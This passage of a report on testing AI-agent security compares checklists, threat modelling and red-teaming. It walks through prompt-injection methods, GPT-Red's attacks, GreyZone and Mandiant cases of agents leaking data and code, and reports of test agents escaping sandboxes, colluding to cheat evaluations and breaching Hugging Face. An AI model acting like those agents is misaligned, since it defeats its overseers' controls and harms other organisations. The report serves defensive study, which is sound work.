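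If an agent remembers things between sessions, one attempt can affect the next. The tester should normally restore the same starting state before each attempt so that the 200 attempts are comparable. But an attack may also work by leaving something in memory for later, and a tester who always cleared the memory would miss it, so the plan needs a separate test that runs over several sessions. Afterwards, the tester has to clean the memory and any backups made during the test. For a similar problem at banks, the European Commission requires a procedure for handling backups that may contain the testers' tools.

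A red team testing an AI agent needs full action logs because the agent chooses some of the steps itself, whereas a conventional tester can describe an attack step by step. The log has to show what the agent read, what the model produced, which tool the software called, and what changed as a result. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose a record of this kind called "decision–action lineage". It is an auditable chain from the source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects, and it includes an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

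They distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. This distinction matters in the first row of the table, where the model's output contained 31 forbidden requests but no forbidden lookup took place. Someone reading only a log of outputs would think the control was useless. A log of actions would show that no forbidden lookup took place, but not how often the shop depended on the control to prevent one.

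Such logs soon become too long to read. The UK's AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. That check matters most for a verdict, because a summary of a log can be wrong.

TIBER-EU testers attack live systems because a copy would be less realistic. The ECB accepts that this could crash a system or expose data, and relies on experienced testers and close supervision to reduce the risk. Harm is harder to contain when the target is an AI agent, because part of the attack runs through software whose next step nobody can fully predict. A manipulated assistant might email a real customer or send an injected instruction to another company's inbox.

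Evaluators can also have trouble containing an agent that nobody has manipulated. On 1 October 2026, the AI Security Institute described recent security changes to its tests of advanced AI and the work that remained. Later that month, it examined why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. An agent that might do this is poorly suited to tests with open internet access.

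The shop should therefore make most of its attempts on a copy of the assistant that contains invented orders and can send mail only to the tester. The shop should also be able to stop the test at once. The DORA rules add a useful precaution by requiring testers to have "kill switches" tied to the scope and dates of the test, so that their tools stop working outside those limits.

A copy can differ from the real system in important ways. For example, a copy made in June wouldn't include the refund service that the developer adds every December. A few final attempts on the real assistant, using only the invented customers, would help reveal such differences with much less risk than 200 live attempts.

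### The UK's principles for testing safeguards

The table depends on a precise statement of what each control should do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* addresses a related problem for companies that build advanced models, setting out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress in many parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards.

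The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines a misuse safeguard as a technical measure that a developer of advanced AI uses to prevent users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. The principles weren't written for the shop's situation, because the shop isn't such a developer and its lookup limit protects an address that the model doesn't contain. Their emphasis on a clear problem statement still applies. A tester can check the claim that "no reply contains another customer's address", whereas "the filter protects customers" is too vague to fail a test.

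The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published later, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The example is meant to connect test results to a decision. The shop's table shows only that two controls worked and one failed, so the owner still has to decide whether the assistant may keep answering email while the shop fixes the log review.

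### Who tests, and what they are told

TIBER-EU always requires an outside threat intelligence provider and strongly encourages outside testers. The ECB reasons that people inside a bank get used to its systems and that outsiders may have more up-to-date skills. The most important banks cannot use internal testers. Other banks need approval to use them, and the European Commission notes that DORA requires an external team at least once in every three tests. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal.

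One advantage of internal testers is that they already know the defences, and a cautious owner should assume that an attacker does too. But the ECB is concerned that nobody can tell how much of the testers' success came from knowledge an outsider couldn't have obtained. Internal testers may also be reluctant to embarrass colleagues, or may have built the control themselves. The ECB suggests adding an experienced outside test manager to an internal team, which seems a reasonable compromise for a company that can't hire a whole outside team.

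Outside testers aren't fully independent either, because the bank selects and pays them and they might want to work for it again. This is one reason a test manager approves the scope and the plan, which makes it harder for the bank to steer its testers away from a weak system. The European Commission also encourages authorities not to use test managers who are supervising the same bank, which may make staff more willing to discuss what went wrong. The shop has no test manager, so its owner should at least keep the original plan and let the auditor compare it with the final report.

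The bank chooses how much to tell the red team. In the ECB's experience, banks learn more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. The bank may share only information that an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained. By the same rule, the shop could give its testers a written description of the lookup limit, which a former developer might remember, but not the owner's password.

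The plan should state what the tester knew in each row, because the meaning of a verdict depends on that knowledge. It should also state what the clerk and the supplier knew. If the owner had warned the clerk to expect a test, a good result would have shown only that the clerk can find suspicious lookups when looking for them.

### Who may see the findings

The full reports of a bank's test could guide a real attack, so the ECB requires the bank to control who can read, copy and keep them. The testers give their report to the control team, which passes it to the relevant defenders and the test manager. The authority can ask for a version of the report without details such as machine names. It also receives the summary and the remediation plan, which the bank may share with authorities in other countries so that it doesn't have to repeat the test.

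Other banks could also benefit from the findings. The ECB encourages authorities to look for common weaknesses across many tests and share them in a suitable form. British regulators publish general lessons from CBEST tests and use them to set their own priorities. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) covers banks, insurers and investment managers, among others.

The shop could follow the same pattern. The owner and the developer need the complete logs, while the clerk needs to see the 31 refused lookups and how they appeared on the page. A business customer who asks about security could receive a list of the controls, the verdicts and the dates of the fixes. The emails that led the model to make those 31 requests should stay in a restricted file, since they might work on another company's assistant that has no lookup limit.

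The model's supplier may be the only company able to make the model less likely to request such lookups, and many other businesses may use the same model. Before the test, the owner should agree on how to report a weakness to the supplier, and the hired tester's contract should permit the report. Otherwise, a rule against disclosing results could keep the supplier and those other businesses from learning about the weakness, even if the shop's own code protects the shop.

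## What does a red-team result prove about a control?

In the shop's test, none of the tester's 200 emails obtained the other customer's address. The owner might draw any of three conclusions from this:

- These 200 attacks failed.
- Attacks of this kind succeed at no more than some known rate.
- The lookup limit stops a dishonest customer.

The log is enough to support the first claim if it shows that the emails arrived and the system was working. The second claim also covers emails not yet sent, so the tester has to define the kind of attack, choose representative examples, and send enough of them to estimate a rate. The third claim is about an attacker who adapts his emails to get past the defence. Supporting it requires an adaptive test that matches his knowledge, access and patience, and some reason to believe that he has no way round the control.

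*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction using a medical trial. In its example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. Expecting the same of other patients is an inference, and calling the treatment superior is a judgement that may also depend on side effects and cost. The researchers argue that people who compare attack success rates (the share of attempts in a test that reach the stated goal) often make such inferences and judgements without enough evidence.

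Some comparisons of attack success rates go wrong because the rates measure different things. Suppose one supplier reports a 2% success rate for attacks on its filter, and another reports 20%. If the first figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded and the second is the share of attackers who succeeded within 50 tries, the second filter is probably better, because 50 independent tries against the first would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

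### What 300 failures can show

Suppose a tester sends 300 emails and none of them works. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and this test couldn't tell the difference. The same formula gives a bound for any number of failures:

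| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule to update a belief about p after each success or failure. If we start by assuming that every value of p is equally likely, 300 failures again put the upper bound at about 1%.

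A 1% success rate per attempt isn't reassuring if attempts are easy to repeat. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and the tester would need roughly 5,800 failures in a row to show that the rate was that low.

The row for 31 attempts applies to the shop's lookup limit, because only 31 emails led the model to request a forbidden order. The 9% bound is less worrying than it looks, because ordinary code enforces the limit. The owner would learn more by having someone read that code and test unusual cases than by sending another thousand emails. The statistics are more useful for assessing the model, which is less predictable.

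An average success rate can also hide how the risk is spread across scenarios. Two systems, each tested in 100 scenarios, could both have an average success rate of 1% for single attempts. In the first, every scenario has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second, one scenario always succeeds and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would expect to succeed in about 63 scenarios in the first system but only one in the second.

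Feng and colleagues estimate this spread from 100 jailbreak attempts per harmful request and use it to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points (1.25 according to their introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks, or of defences, can therefore depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Feng and colleagues warn that their estimates apply only to the requests, attacker, model and judge they tested.

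*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is with a much stricter test, which counts the attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time, but in all five only 3% of the time. The stricter test would help the shop's developer, who needs to reproduce a problem to fix it, but a single success is enough to leak a customer's address.

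### Attackers who learn from failure

Calculations like the 63% assume that an attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. In practice, he can read the assistant's reply, guess why the email failed and change the next one. OpenAI's post on protecting its Atlas browser describes human attackers as trying strategies, learning from the results and reinforcing whatever works. The hundredth email may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first. The attacker can also reuse an email that has worked, so later attempts may have a far better chance than 1%.

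*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this feedback. A language model attacked another model, either making each attempt independently or seeing the result of each query before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, especially when the number of queries was larger.

A tester's attempts may not be independent either. If 300 emails are rewordings of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten attempts and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

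Counting whole campaigns makes more sense for an attacker who learns. A tester who spends two days refining 300 emails and fails provides one trial of a two-day campaign. If ten testers work separately and all fail, the 26% bound applies to the chance that another tester of the same kind would succeed. Few organisations could afford enough campaigns to get a low bound, so a claim that a control stops a skilled attacker usually also depends on an argument about how the control works.

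### What counts as a successful attack

Baek and colleagues, who reviewed 66 studies of agent security, distinguish three levels of attack success. In model compromise, the attack changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. In system impact, it has a verifiable effect that is unauthorised, harmful or lasting. At the shop, 31 of the 200 emails changed the model's chosen action, but no address was released. The attack success rate is therefore 15.5% for agent compromise and 0% for system impact, and a report that gave either rate without the level would mislead readers.

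The agent's words are poor evidence of how an attack affected the system. A manipulated assistant may claim to have sent data when the tool call failed, or write a harmless reply after changing a record. Checking the state of the system gives better evidence. The shop's tester could search the outgoing mail for the invented customer's address and compare the order database before and after each attempt.

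Even this can miss a success, for instance if the address appears in an unusual format. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge a tester uses from an ideal judge that always applies the success criteria correctly. If the shop's judge misses half of all successful attacks, 300 apparent failures support an upper bound of about 2%, not 1%. A judge can also report successes that didn't happen. If it wrongly flags one in 100 failed attempts as a success, it would report about three successes in 300 attempts when there were none.

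An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the judge. Wallace and colleagues found that attacker models often used ambiguous cases, in which a harmless answer technically broke a rule that the judge enforced. For the shop, it would be sensible to have a person check every reported success and a random sample of the failures. Checking only the successes would correct only the errors that make the control look weak.

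### Who tests the testing service?

An owner with little money might use an automated red-teaming service, which generates attacks and submits them to the agent. If the service finds nothing, the agent may have resisted well, or the service's attacks may have been weak. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for evaluating these services.

GreyZone has 46 scenarios in ten open-source agent applications, built by other developers for uses such as email, banking and home automation. Each scenario sets the starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may do. In one, the service acts as a seller who can post a product review but can't read customers' orders. A customer's agent then reads the reviews as part of an ordinary task, and the service succeeds if the agent emails the customer's data to the seller.

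An "oracle", a program separate from the service, determines the result from records of what the agent did and the state of the application. Zhou and colleagues record the service's own verdict separately. They also distinguish failed attacks from timeouts and other errors, since an attack that never reached the agent does not test its defences.

They have connected four services to the benchmark: Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam. So far they have reported only two attacks, both by Promptfoo:

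- **Letta Code, a coding agent.** Promptfoo tried to obtain a secret credential and used all ten messages it was allowed. None of the agent's replies contained the credential, and the oracle recorded a failure. However, the agent did agree to run a diagnostic test, and Promptfoo used the result to justify a more specific request.
- **Clawith, a system of several agents for businesses.** Promptfoo had five messages to obtain details from a confidential memo. The agent refused at first, but accepted an unverified claim of permission in the fourth round. In the fifth, it fetched the details from a private agent and posted them in a group chat. The oracle found all three protected values.

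The second result disproves any claim that Clawith's agents, set up in this way, would never disclose the memo, because one verified success is a counterexample. It also shows why the number of messages matters, since a test that stopped after three would have recorded a failed attack.

The first result is much weaker evidence. If the whole ten-message attack counts as one trial, the upper bound on its chance of success is 95%. The two agents also ran on different models and faced different goals and message limits, so the results don't show that Letta Code is safer than Clawith. Zhou and colleagues don't make this comparison. They say that a negative result doesn't show that an agent is secure, and that their local copies and simulated services may leave out restrictions found in real deployments.

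The benchmark therefore doesn't yet show which service is best. The shop could still use part of the benchmark's method by giving a service a copy of the assistant with a known weakness. If the service doesn't find that weakness, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that none exist.

### What GPT-Red was allowed to do

GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It learned by attacking a range of defending models while they learned to resist. OpenAI then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. It announced the work in July 2026.

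For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can change one tool response or a small set of non-privileged files, such as downloaded reports, but not privileged files, which include the user's standing instructions to the agent. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original content it may alter. It can query the defending model a limited number of times, and sometimes receives a record of everything the model did in response and the probabilities the model gave to its words.

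A dishonest customer at the shop also controls just one piece of text, his email. But he sees only the assistant's replies, so GPT-Red often gets far more feedback than he would.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that gap probably comes from access to the defender, because an untrained attacker, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without queries and did much better when it could test its attempts. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red isn't better than humans at everything, since people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

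The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole task domain left out of training | The model's success rate was above 50% and reached 89% |
| Human attacks from the competition, run again | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |

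The first figure is the most impressive, but the shop can't treat it as the chance that an attack in a customer's email would succeed. It covers direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user or in another message that ranks below the instructions under attack. The shop's software may instead present the email as outside content, which would make the injection indirect. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure shows how well it resists an attacker it trained against. The tests on material left out of training are better evidence about unfamiliar attacks, although Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

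None of these rates applies to an attacker who controls several tools at once, has changed a privileged file, or has stolen a password. They are also weaker evidence about attacks through images or over several turns of conversation, because GPT-Red had less training on both. The rates may be too high for other attackers, because the test in the competition's scenarios left out the protections OpenAI places around its models, and few attackers have GPT-Red's computing power.

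OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real system: cutting an item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed on a simulation can work on the real system, but not how often attacks would succeed against other agents.

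### From a tested attack to a general claim

Baek and colleagues distinguish protection against a tested attack from evidence for a broader security claim. They looked closely at 22 studies that attacked agents and had released code, data or other materials. Only seven tested a defence, and the reviewers caution that this number does not measure how thorough those tests were. Sixteen of the 22 studied single agents, so there is less evidence about agents that pass work to each other. The reviewers may have missed relevant work because they selected studies with public materials.

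Two of the studies show how generalising from one attack to another can mislead. AiTM tested attackers who tamper with messages between agents, and found that agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. MAMA tested whether one agent could extract personal data held by another, and found that chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. Baek and colleagues see no contradiction, because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different harms. A developer who read only MAMA might choose a chain for security and make tampering easier.

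Red-team results often fail to account for time as well, even though some attacks take effect only in a later session. Baek and colleagues want evaluators to report how long the interaction lasted, what the agent retained, and whether a compromise survived into another session.

They also recommend reporting how well the agent still does its legitimate work. The shop could stop every email attack by having the assistant answer nothing. Less obviously, a filter could block all 300 test injections along with a tenth of honest customers' emails.

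### When a result goes out of date

It will always be true that 200 particular emails failed on a particular day, but a claim about future attacks can stop being true when the system changes. To make a test reproducible, Baek and colleagues recommend recording the model, prompts, tools, permissions, starting memory and environment, and how the agents are connected. The same record can help the owner decide what to retest, because a result should be rechecked when something it depended on has changed.

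| Change at the shop | What needs retesting | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | How often emails lead to forbidden requests, and whether the check on replies recognises the new model's way of writing addresses | The lookup limit, if its code and the form of the requests are the same |
| The developer adds the refund tool | What a dishonest customer can obtain | The lookup limit's refusals |
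| The assistant's account gains access to another table | The claim that the assistant receives only the sender's orders | The check on replies, for the formats already tested |
| The assistant starts to remember earlier emails | Attacks that run over several sessions | Results for single emails, if the tester starts with an empty memory |

After a model change, testers need time to look for new attacks as well as repeat the ones that worked before. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models and found that the attacks it had discovered for one model didn't always work on the other eight. A new model might therefore resist every attack the testers have on file and still be open to others.

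A red-team result can also go out of date when only the attackers change. Human red-teamers successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. An owner who retested only after changing the system would have missed this increase.

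## What has each method caught and missed in practice?

Red-team results are evidence about particular controls, not about whether an organisation learns more from a checklist or a threat model. Two studies led by Rock Stevens of the University of Maryland address that question more directly, although both concern ordinary IT rather than AI. In one, researchers taught threat modelling to the people who defend New York City's computers. In the other, they looked for problems that would remain even if an organisation followed its checklist perfectly.

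### Two hours of training in New York

New York City Cyber Command protects 143 city departments, agencies and offices with more than 300,000 employees. Until 2017 it didn't use threat modelling and relied mainly on commercial products that met city and industry guidelines. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe teaching one threat modelling method to 25 of Cyber Command's 67 staff and following the results for 120 days.

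The Center of Gravity method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The analyst states an objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one the others depend on. The analyst then works out what that asset needs to function, what would stop it functioning, and who or what could cause that. Finally, the analyst plans defences. Because the method starts from an objective and covers accidents as well as attackers, it is closer to MATRA than to a purely adversary-centred analysis.

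Each participant attended a one-hour class, then had an hour-long session to apply the method to their own job. The analysis took 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own estimate, 33% were new, 31% would improve on something the city already did, and the city already had the remaining 36% sufficiently in place. (The paper's introduction calls the first two groups together "new and unimplemented", which seems generous to the second.)

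The city adopted many of the proposals, and the researchers could measure the effect of three:

| What the city did | What happened within 120 days |
|---|---|
| Required a second proof of identity at login for 80 accounts | Attempts from abroad to take over seven privileged accounts failed, five of them at the second step |
| Installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers that had none | The software detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical and 135 of high severity |
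| Invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours | Seventeen researchers took part and found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

The five accounts are the best evidence, because the attacker had apparently got past the password and that part of the network had no second login step before the training. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret. The city's lead engineer for the monitoring software said that any of them could have led to a successful attack or a loss of service, but nobody knows how many would have. Software monitoring 1,331 previously unmonitored computers is also likely to detect something, whatever the city's reason for installing it.

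The study had no comparison group because the researchers were working in a live organisation. The city might have introduced the second login step that year anyway. The participants were volunteers, and two of the city's own leaders judged the quality of their plans.

These measures are ordinary. A checklist item on multi-factor authentication would have covered the first. Stevens and colleagues treat this as an important finding, because the city already complied with the applicable standards and still lacked them. Threat modelling caught what the city's existing checklists had missed, but a better checklist might have caught it too. Part of the benefit may have come simply from asking people to think about the systems they worked on. Before the training, 13 of the 25 participants weren't sure which security programmes or policies applied.

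Some of the findings would be much harder to get from a general list. Four participants realised that their work depended on personal relationships with people in other organisations, which could disappear when those people left. One remedy was a written agreement with law enforcement agencies on sharing information about threats.

The two leaders thought that 24 of the 25 plans the method produced would address the threats identified, but that nine lacked the detail needed to carry them out. One security analyst, for example, had written "Better change control" without saying what should change. The study can't show what the participants overlooked, because nobody had an independent list of the city's weaknesses to compare with theirs.

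### What perfect compliance leaves open

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined the checklists in three American standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and part of the security of the electric grid. They imagined an organisation that complied with every word of its standard and asked what could still go wrong.

At least three researchers read each standard line by line. They worked independently at first, then discarded any finding on which they couldn't all agree. This left 148 security problems. The tax standard had 81 of them across 309 controls, and the researchers rated two as extremely high risk and 13 as high. These are some of the problems in that standard:

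- After a break-in, technicians may restore a system from a backup without checking the backup first. They could restore the intruder's access along with the data.
- The organisation must keep an inventory of its devices, but needn't compare it with a record of the devices that ought to be there. An intruder's computer could end up on the inventory as a legitimate one.
- Someone must review the access policy after a "significant change". The standard doesn't define significant or say who should do the review, so a manager who wants to avoid one can decide that no change was significant.

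At least one type of requirement in the standard made security worse. It forced people to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. Without the standard, an organisation might have chosen a better policy.

Four compliance experts assessed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36, considered ten plausible elsewhere, and rejected three. The researchers deliberately included more of the serious problems in this sample, so these proportions may not apply to the other 99.

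Two of the experts worked at New York City Cyber Command and could check their own network. They confirmed 17 of the 20 problems they were given from the tax standard, called one plausible and rejected two. In both rejected cases, the city did more than the standard required. One of these problems was that the standard didn't protect the names of a taxpayer's relatives, but the city encrypts whole tax records. A real organisation can therefore be safer than the hypothetical one in the study, but the checklist isn't the reason, and another organisation might do only what the text requires.

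The assumption of literal compliance reflects how some auditors use the standards. All four experts had seen auditors go through them line by line, although NIST has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to serve as audit checklists.

The study doesn't measure how much harm the standards prevent. That would require comparing organisations that comply with similar ones that don't. Most of the 148 problems are judgements about a text rather than records of a breach. The paper does mention one well-known breach, at the retailer Target in November 2013, two months after auditors certified the company as compliant with the payment card standard. Certified companies can therefore still be breached, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

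Another weakness is that many organisations, according to Stevens and colleagues, do their compliance work shortly before an audit and neglect it afterwards. One participant in the New York study said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment".

### Four failures that a list would name

For AI agents, much of the evidence comes from companies that attack them for a living. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of assessments by the company's AI red team, which tested everything from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same four failures, whatever software the developers had built it with:

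| Failure | What the testers found | What NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who may use the agent | Agents that held individual users' credentials answered anyone authorised on the internal network | Restrict each agent to named users, and give it only the permissions of the person asking |
| Tools that can run any code | Someone who influenced the model's output could run commands on the computer | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them and permit only a few commands |
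| No limits on outbound traffic | Data could leave freely, and attackers could connect to the agent's environment directly | Block all outbound connections except those the task needs |
| Exposed secrets | The agent could read passwords and access tokens in its own environment | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived tokens |

The same weaknesses keep appearing in different products, which is a strong argument for checklists. An assessor can predict these weaknesses without studying each product in depth. Each fits on one line of a form, and a colleague with no attack experience could check most of them in an afternoon. It would be a waste to pay a skilled red team to find that the shop's assistant accepts requests from anyone on the network.

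However, the testers found these failures by attacking agents, before the list existed. The word "typically" also gives no rate, so an organisation can't use the findings to estimate how likely its own agent is to have each failure.

A checklist would also need careful wording to catch the second failure. Developers often have another model review each command, or they limit the agent to approved commands. An assessor would probably accept either as a control on code execution. NVIDIA regards both as weak, because coding agents need to run tests and install packages, and an attacker who influences those commands can make them do almost anything. The checklist item should therefore require a control that the model can't influence.

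The four controls aren't interchangeable. Strict limits on outbound traffic slowed the testers down, because they had to do everything through the agent, but they could often still get credentials because the agent disclosed them in the chat. A score of three out of four is therefore not very reassuring unless the shop knows which control it failed.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports similar neglect of the basics in the March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026). It found that organisations often had no inventory of their AI systems and no list of the software components in them. In one case, a company's leaders told their security team to prevent model theft and the poisoning of training data, but the application used another company's model over the internet and contained no model or training data of its own. In another case, the real problem was that developers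 had stored chatbot conversations in the browser history, where someone could steal or alter them from the user's computer.

Those leaders had started from a list of attacks that was reasonable for some other system, and had not traced a route an attacker could take through their own. Mandiant noticed the mismatch while doing threat modelling for its clients, so the example counts against worrying about attackers without analysing the system, rather than against proper threat modelling.

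The head of Mandiant's consulting business gives a simpler example in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*. At a financial company, his red team found an unencrypted connection between an AI system and the browser, which an ordinary web application checklist would have caught.

In several tests, Mandiant's red team used SQL injection through a chatbot's interface, such as an order-number lookup, to retrieve records from the order system. This finding could easily apply to the shop, where an analyst who spent the whole week on prompt injection might never check whether the developer had protected the assistant's database queries against this older attack.

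### An approved destination

A simple checklist would probably have missed an attack that got past a company's limits on outbound traffic. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes the attack, drawing on Mandiant's September report. Mandiant's testers targeted the company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. Because GitHub was an approved domain, the assistant could copy sensitive internal repositories and send them to the testers' account.

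An assessor who asked whether the company restricted the assistant's outbound traffic to approved domains could have marked that control as met. The company presumably approved GitHub for good reasons, but anyone can open an account there, so an outsider could collect the code from an approved domain. The booking assistant in the MATRA study had a similar gap, because its sandbox blocked uploads but left email and Telegram open.

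An analyst who worked backwards from "an outsider obtains our code" would have to ask which permitted destinations an outsider can read, and would fairly quickly identify GitHub. A fix can then go on a checklist, such as approving particular accounts rather than whole domains, or preventing the assistant from using credentials supplied in a conversation.

This is still an argument by analogy. Mandiant's testers found the route by attacking the assistant, which shows that the route existed and that a real assistant would follow it, but doesn't prove that an analyst with a diagram would have found it.

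Two other findings from Mandiant's testers have the same structure. One customer's chatbot removed malicious code from messages before displaying them. But the application also kept the original messages in a log, and when the testers asked the chatbot to summarise the log, the code ran and gave them access to other parts of the company's cloud. An assessor who tested the control in the chat window would have seen it work. In the other case, a company's leak-prevention software relied on labels that marked data as sensitive, and an attacker could bypass the software by changing those labels.

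The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also describes a real intrusion at a software company. An attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned, and the developer's computer installed it. The attacker then stole access tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal repositories. Finally, the attacker poisoned a package under the company's own name, which another employee installed.

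Most of the controls Mandiant recommends in response would fit on a checklist, such as checking recommended packages against an approved list, keeping credentials away from the assistant, and routing package downloads through an internal store. Any of these might have interrupted the attack. But the order of events matters, because at the attack's last step, an approved list that accepted everything published under the company's own name would have accepted the poisoned package too.

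Help Net Security also reports a case without an attacker, like the mistaken cancellation in the MATRA study. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other services in under an hour, running up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupting ongoing business transactions. A checklist needs only an item requiring a spending limit to cover this case, and an analyst who thought of an attacker trying to waste the company's money might reach the same control.

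### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. No outside attacker was directing the agents. OpenAI was running the tests in sandboxes, which it describes as restricting what code a model can run.

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the board was on a shared server for software packages, and that 700 agents worked together on the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to do well in the test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they developed a way to cheat within four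 hours, then spent several days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

With these reports in hand, anyone can invent an assessment that would have prevented the incident. The following is therefore hindsight.

A checklist item requiring each agent to run in its own sandbox would have passed, because each one did. A stricter item, requiring that no agent can pass data to another, would have failed if the assessor had tested it through the shared server, but might have passed if the assessor had tested only direct connections between sandboxes. The server would have been easy to overlook as a message channel because its purpose was to supply software.

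A checklist item on monitoring would probably have passed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. In the terms of the shop's test table, the control detected the activity, and the failure came afterwards. A useful item would have to cover the response, including who may stop a test and what evidence is enough to do so.

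An adversary-centred analysis would have depended on its list of attackers. An analyst who listed only criminals, foreign states and disloyal employees would have looked for ways into OpenAI, but these agents were already inside and getting out. The analyst would have needed to list the agents themselves, and early in the year might have doubted that they were at all inclined to cause harm.

There was evidence of this behaviour by July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found it had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. An analyst who knew this could have written down a goal (a better score), an entry point (whatever the sandbox can reach) and a list of shared services. The package server would then have stood out as a step common to many routes. The analyst seems much less likely to have predicted a break-in at another company, but could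 have recommended closing the channel without predicting the target.

Either method might have failed if its scope was too narrow. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that safeguards the company uses in production would have recognised the incident as unsafe. An assessment limited to customer products could have confirmed that those safeguards existed without checking whether they also covered research.

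OpenAI's planned changes include network protections across its research systems, regular automated security testing, better monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. An assessor could turn these into a checklist. The company also concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, because the agents pursued aims their developers didn't want. Its plan therefore includes changes to how it trains models, which neither method is designed to judge.

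### Which threats do existing frameworks leave out?

The agents in that incident worked together, and existing guidance seems weak on multi-agent systems. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 AI-generated threats and found five that no framework covered.

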